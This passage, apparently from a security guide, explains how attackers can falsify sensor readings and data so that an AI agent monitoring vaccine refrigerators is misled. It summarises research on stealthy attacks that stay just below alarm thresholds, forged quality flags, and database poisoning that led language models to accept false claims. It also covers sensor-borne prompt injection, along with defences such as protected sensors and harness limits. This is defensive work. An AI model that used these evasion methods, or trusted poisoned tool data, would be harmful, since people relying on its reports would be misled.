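| Estimate | 0.1 °C | 2.1 °C |
| Residuals | −0.1, 0 and 0.1 °C | −0.1, 0 and 0.1 °C |
| ‖r‖ | 0.14 °C | 0.14 °C |

The agent logs 2.1 °C as normal, although the coldest sensor is cold enough to destroy the vaccine. If the attacker could raise only the first two readings, ‖r‖ would be 1.51 °C, above the threshold of 0.62 °C calculated earlier for three accurate sensors.

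An attacker who controls fewer sensors can still introduce a small error. Liu and colleagues describe a more general attack that exploits the measurement errors a residual test has to tolerate. If the three sensors would otherwise agree exactly, the attacker could raise one by 0.76 °C without exceeding the threshold, moving the average by 0.25 °C. Raising two sensors by the same amount moves it by 0.5 °C. An attacker who controls all three can move the average by any amount.

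Liu and colleagues proved that when m measurements are used to estimate n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls more than m − n of the measurements can always carry out an undetectable attack. For the refrigerator, that means all three measurements. In a large system, far fewer may be enough, because each unknown quantity affects only a few meters. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, changing 10 was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one estimated quantity.

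The proof relies on strong assumptions. The attacker has to know H, which in a power grid changes with maintenance and equipment failures, and has to be able to alter the right meters, many of which are in guarded substations. The equations are also a linear approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids. Experienced operators might notice that something is wrong even if the attack passes the residual test.

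The defence is to protect enough measurements from tampering. If nobody can tamper with the third thermometer, the third entry of a has to be zero. Since all three entries are equal, c is then zero too, and the undetectable attack is impossible. In general, the protected measurements must be enough on their own to determine every unknown quantity, so a health service with 57 refrigerators would need a protected thermometer in each.

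### Staying just below the alarm

An attacker who cannot avoid the residual test can still keep every residual slightly below its threshold. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, studied an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who adapts if the operator changes them. They measured how far this attacker can push the system per unit of time, and compared this with the average time between false alarms. They did not measure the detection rate because it is zero by definition for such an attacker.

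The same measure works for the refrigerator's two daily tests, the single-residual test and the cumulative test, with the earlier alarm threshold of 1.0 °C and allowance of 0.3 °C.

| | Largest hidden error on day 1 | On each later day | Average over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-residual test | 1.0 °C | 1.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Cumulative test | 1.3 °C | 0.3 °C | 0.33 °C |

These figures don't account for errors in the prediction itself. The cumulative test lets the attacker introduce a slightly larger error at the start, but after that the allowance is used up.

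The damage is greater if the model predicts each reading from the previous one, because every prediction then starts from a false value and the small errors build up. Urbina and colleagues tested this on a real tank in a small water-treatment plant. The controller closed the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres. An attacker who reported a slower rise than the real one could flood the tank without any reading looking odd. The single-residual test prevented an overflow only when its threshold was tight enough to cause many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented one with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms. That would be far too often for a clinic, but the plant's model worked in one-second steps, so the rate was about one false alarm in 10,000 steps.

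A better model also helped, mostly by delaying the damage. In another part of the plant, the attacker falsified the acidity reading so that a pump kept adding acid. With the most detailed model, the water took more than five minutes to become acidic enough to damage equipment, compared with less than three with the simpler models. Given enough time, the attacker succeeded against every model.

No residual test can detect an attacker who controls every sensor and every device that acts on the system, because that attacker can report exactly what the model predicts while doing something else. In the clinic, such an attacker could falsify the thermometer and power meter readings and also switch off the compressor.

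### False counts on city streets

Unlike the refrigerator, which has more sensors than unknown temperatures, a city has far fewer sensors than streets. In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) used hourly data from 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne, which cover 1.18% of the city's walkable street segments. A program estimated the number of people on all the other segments. To catch false counts, it compared each count with its prediction and checked that the number of people entering a junction matched the number leaving, allowing for buildings, stations and car parks.

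The researchers simulated an attacker who knew everything about the program, including its alarm threshold. They measured the share of pedestrian-hours that the attacker could make the program assign to the wrong streets.

| Counters under the attacker's control | Without the junction check | With the junction check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 62.8% | About 51% |

The check removed more than half of the damage when the attacker controlled one counter, but only about a fifth when the attacker controlled 20, because an attacker with 20 counters can report a made-up flow of people that nearly balances at every junction. The true worst-case damage may be higher in every cell, since the search may not have found the most damaging attack.

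The check reduced the damage from an attack on five counters by 39% when it used the real street map, but by only 9% when the researchers replaced the map with a network that simply linked nearby segments. A program can learn that neighbouring sensors usually agree, but an attacker can make false readings agree as well. The street map adds the constraint that people who walk into a junction must also leave it.

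Slow changes remained difficult to detect. When an attacker with five counters replayed old data, the program took a median of 15 hours to detect it and missed 3% of attacks within a week. When the false counts drifted away from the truth over 30 days, the median rose to 79 hours and the program missed 26% within a week. The paper calls these slow attacks "effectively invisible" within a week, which its figures don't quite support, but every other method in the comparison took longer to detect them.

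### What a language model notices

In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) chose an error just outside the normal range. Their agent was a statistical program that tracked electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation. Its usual error was about 403 megawatts (MW). The researchers added 600 MW to the true demand for ten consecutive hourly readings. The program gives each new reading only partial weight, so its estimate moved gradually, by up to 490 MW, and recovered within three readings after the attack ended.

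GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini wrote a one-sentence explanation of each action for the operators. None of the 30 explanations written during the attack mentioned a problem with the data, and one described the response to a false reading as routine.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models cannot detect false readings. The prompt told them to focus on practical implications and "not the math", and the researchers tried only one size of error and did not compare the models with a simple statistical test. In the example they print, the false reading was 480 MW above the forecast, not much more than the program's usual error, so a model that saw only that hour had little reason to suspect it. The experiment does show that a fluent explanation of an agent's action is no evidence that the reading behind it was true.

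*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the model itself draws the conclusion from false data. The researchers added false entries to a database with 42 million records about a company's software. The entries described a nonexistent function that supposedly made user input safe before it reached another database. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then used a query tool to find out whether the software was protected. In all 269 valid trials, they accepted the false entries and concluded that it was. Six of these answers included caveats, which the researchers judged not to affect the conclusion.

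The question's wording had a large effect. When the researchers asked three of the models for a general analysis instead of a yes-or-no answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false claim in 3.3% of trials, GPT-5-mini in 6.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55.2%. The refrigerator agent's usual question, whether the temperature is between 2 and 8 °C, is a yes-or-no question.

More convincing forgeries also fooled these three models more often. Entries with suspicious names never fooled them, entries with reasonable names but a visible inconsistency fooled them in 15 to 32% of trials, and entries that followed the database's conventions always fooled them. A false temperature such as 4.9 °C is easier to make convincing than a false function, because it has no name or context to get wrong.

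Stricter system prompts, which told the models to verify all tool responses or treat all external data as potentially compromised, had no measurable effect. The models acknowledged the instructions in their reasoning but accepted the data anyway. The researchers also asked the models to review their first answer and consider whether any data could be unreliable.

When the data were false, Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected every time, GPT-5-mini in 96.7% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.3%. Each model objected exactly as often when the data were correct, so its objections did not help distinguish false data from correct data. The models did much better when the question named the suspicious entry and suggested that an attacker had inserted it, catching 96.7 to 100% of the false data, but a defender would have to know which entry was suspicious to write that question.

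A second source of evidence helped without such a hint. When three of the models could also search the source code, which did not contain the function, acceptance fell from 100% to 0% for two of them and to 25% for GPT-5-mini. Each model had only ten trials, and the search gave a clear contradiction. An attacker could try to falsify the source code too, but would need access to a separate system where other people review changes. The clinic's equivalent is a second thermometer whose readings go to a database with a different password.

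Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also recommend giving the agent's tools read-only access. This prevents anyone from changing the data through the agent's connection, whichever model the agent uses. It does not stop someone who can write to the database another way, such as the clinic's employee.

### Forged flags

An attacker who can change a reading can often change its quality flag as well. The refrigerator's validator repeats the range check, so it would reject −127 °C even if the flag were forged to "pass". But it relies on the flag for tests it does not repeat, such as the spike test. If that test gave the reading a flag of 4 (fail) because of the sudden drop from 11.4 to 4.9 °C, the employee could change the 4 to a 1 (pass).

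Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues edited a genuine record so that it described a function as safe and reviewed by the security team. Three models trusted the edited record in 96.6 to 100% of trials, even when the earlier version was shown beside it. They treated the change as an ordinary update.

In *Silent Subversion*, Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026) examined forged status reports in NASA's simulator for small satellites. They built a malicious component that sent data in the name of the star tracker, the instrument that works out which way a satellite is pointing. The ground station accepted the data because the format and timing were right. Operators rely on status fields to tell whether an instrument is working, but nothing compares those fields with the hardware. A malicious component could therefore switch off the real star tracker and keep reporting that the tracker was working.

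Signatures can prevent this if each device has its own key and signs the flag together with the value. Vanlyssel and colleagues point out, however, that small satellites have little computing power to spare for signatures. It is easier for the clinic to have the validator recalculate the important flags from the readings. This check fails only if the attacker has also falsified the earlier readings.

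### True readings that look false

An attacker can get a true reading rejected instead of inserting a false one. If the attacker puts flag 4 on a correct reading of 12.0 °C, the validator returns the error "bad quality flag", and the agent never receives the temperature. Staff don't see it either, because the validator in the earlier pseudocode sends them only readings that fall outside the plausible range or carry flag 3.

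False readings from some sensors can also cause a program to reject correct readings from others. A common way to clean up grid measurements is to remove the measurement with the largest residual and repeat the test. Engineers have long known that several related errors can give a correct measurement the largest residual, as Liu and colleagues explain. Suppose an attacker has falsified the first two of the three sensor readings, 5.1, 5.3 and 12.0 °C. The correct reading has the largest residual, so the program removes it, and the other two are close enough to pass the test.

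The rate-of-change test can prolong an attack in the same way. If the attacker reports 5.0 °C while the refrigerator warms to 12.0 °C and then stops falsifying readings, the first true reading looks like an impossible jump of 7 °C. The validator rejects two true readings before its limit on the change grows enough to accept the third.

The validator should therefore send staff every rejected reading that would have warranted an alert, whichever test it failed. An attacker who causes such a rejection then prompts an employee to check the refrigerator, which the attacker usually wants to avoid.

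The remaining danger is that an attacker could deliberately set off so many alarms that staff stop responding or switch the check off. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues ran their program on data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Melbourne's pedestrian counts fell to around a tenth of their usual level without any attack. The program flagged 42% of the hours in the first month, and a simple fixed threshold flagged 83%.

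### What strict parsing prevents

Requiring a temperature to be a number does not stop a false 4.9, but it keeps instructions out of that field. Dorzhiev (2026) showed in *RIPA* that text and speech picked up by a robot's sensors can carry instructions that redirect the language model controlling it. The validator can keep such instructions out of other fields by requiring the unit to be "°C", flags to come from a fixed list and timestamps to be valid times. It should build the model's text from these fields alone, without the free-text comments.

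### Limits on a single reading

Since a skilled attacker can pass every check, the clinic also has to limit what the agent can do with a reading that nothing else confirms. This limit works even if nobody detects the false reading. Urbina and colleagues make the related point that an automatic response to an alarm should not put a system in an unsafe state, even if the alarm is false.

For example, an agent that could adjust the thermostat freely might respond to a false reading of 12.0 °C by cooling the refrigerator until the vaccine froze. The attacker would not need to touch the refrigerator. If the harness allows one change of 0.5 °C and requires a person to approve any more, a refrigerator at 5.0 °C can fall only to about 4.5 °C, which is safe for the vaccine.

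| Action | What the harness should require |
|---|---|
| Raise an alert | One reading outside the target range, or two missing readings |
| Close an alert | Normal readings from two independent thermometers and confirmation by an employee |
| Adjust the thermostat | Agreement between both thermometers, with at most 0.5 °C before a person approves more |
| Discard vaccine | Not available to the agent |

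Raising an alert needs the least evidence because a false alert leads only to an unnecessary visit. The harness has to enforce these rules in code because the stricter prompts achieved little in *Oracle Poisoning*.

The table does not cover the agent's most common action, which is to log a normal reading and do nothing. If an attacker reports 5.0 °C from the beginning, no alert opens and the harness has nothing to block. The clinic can limit how long this lasts by having an employee read a separate thermometer at opening and closing. A false reading could then hide a warm refrigerator for a night, or for a weekend if nobody comes in.
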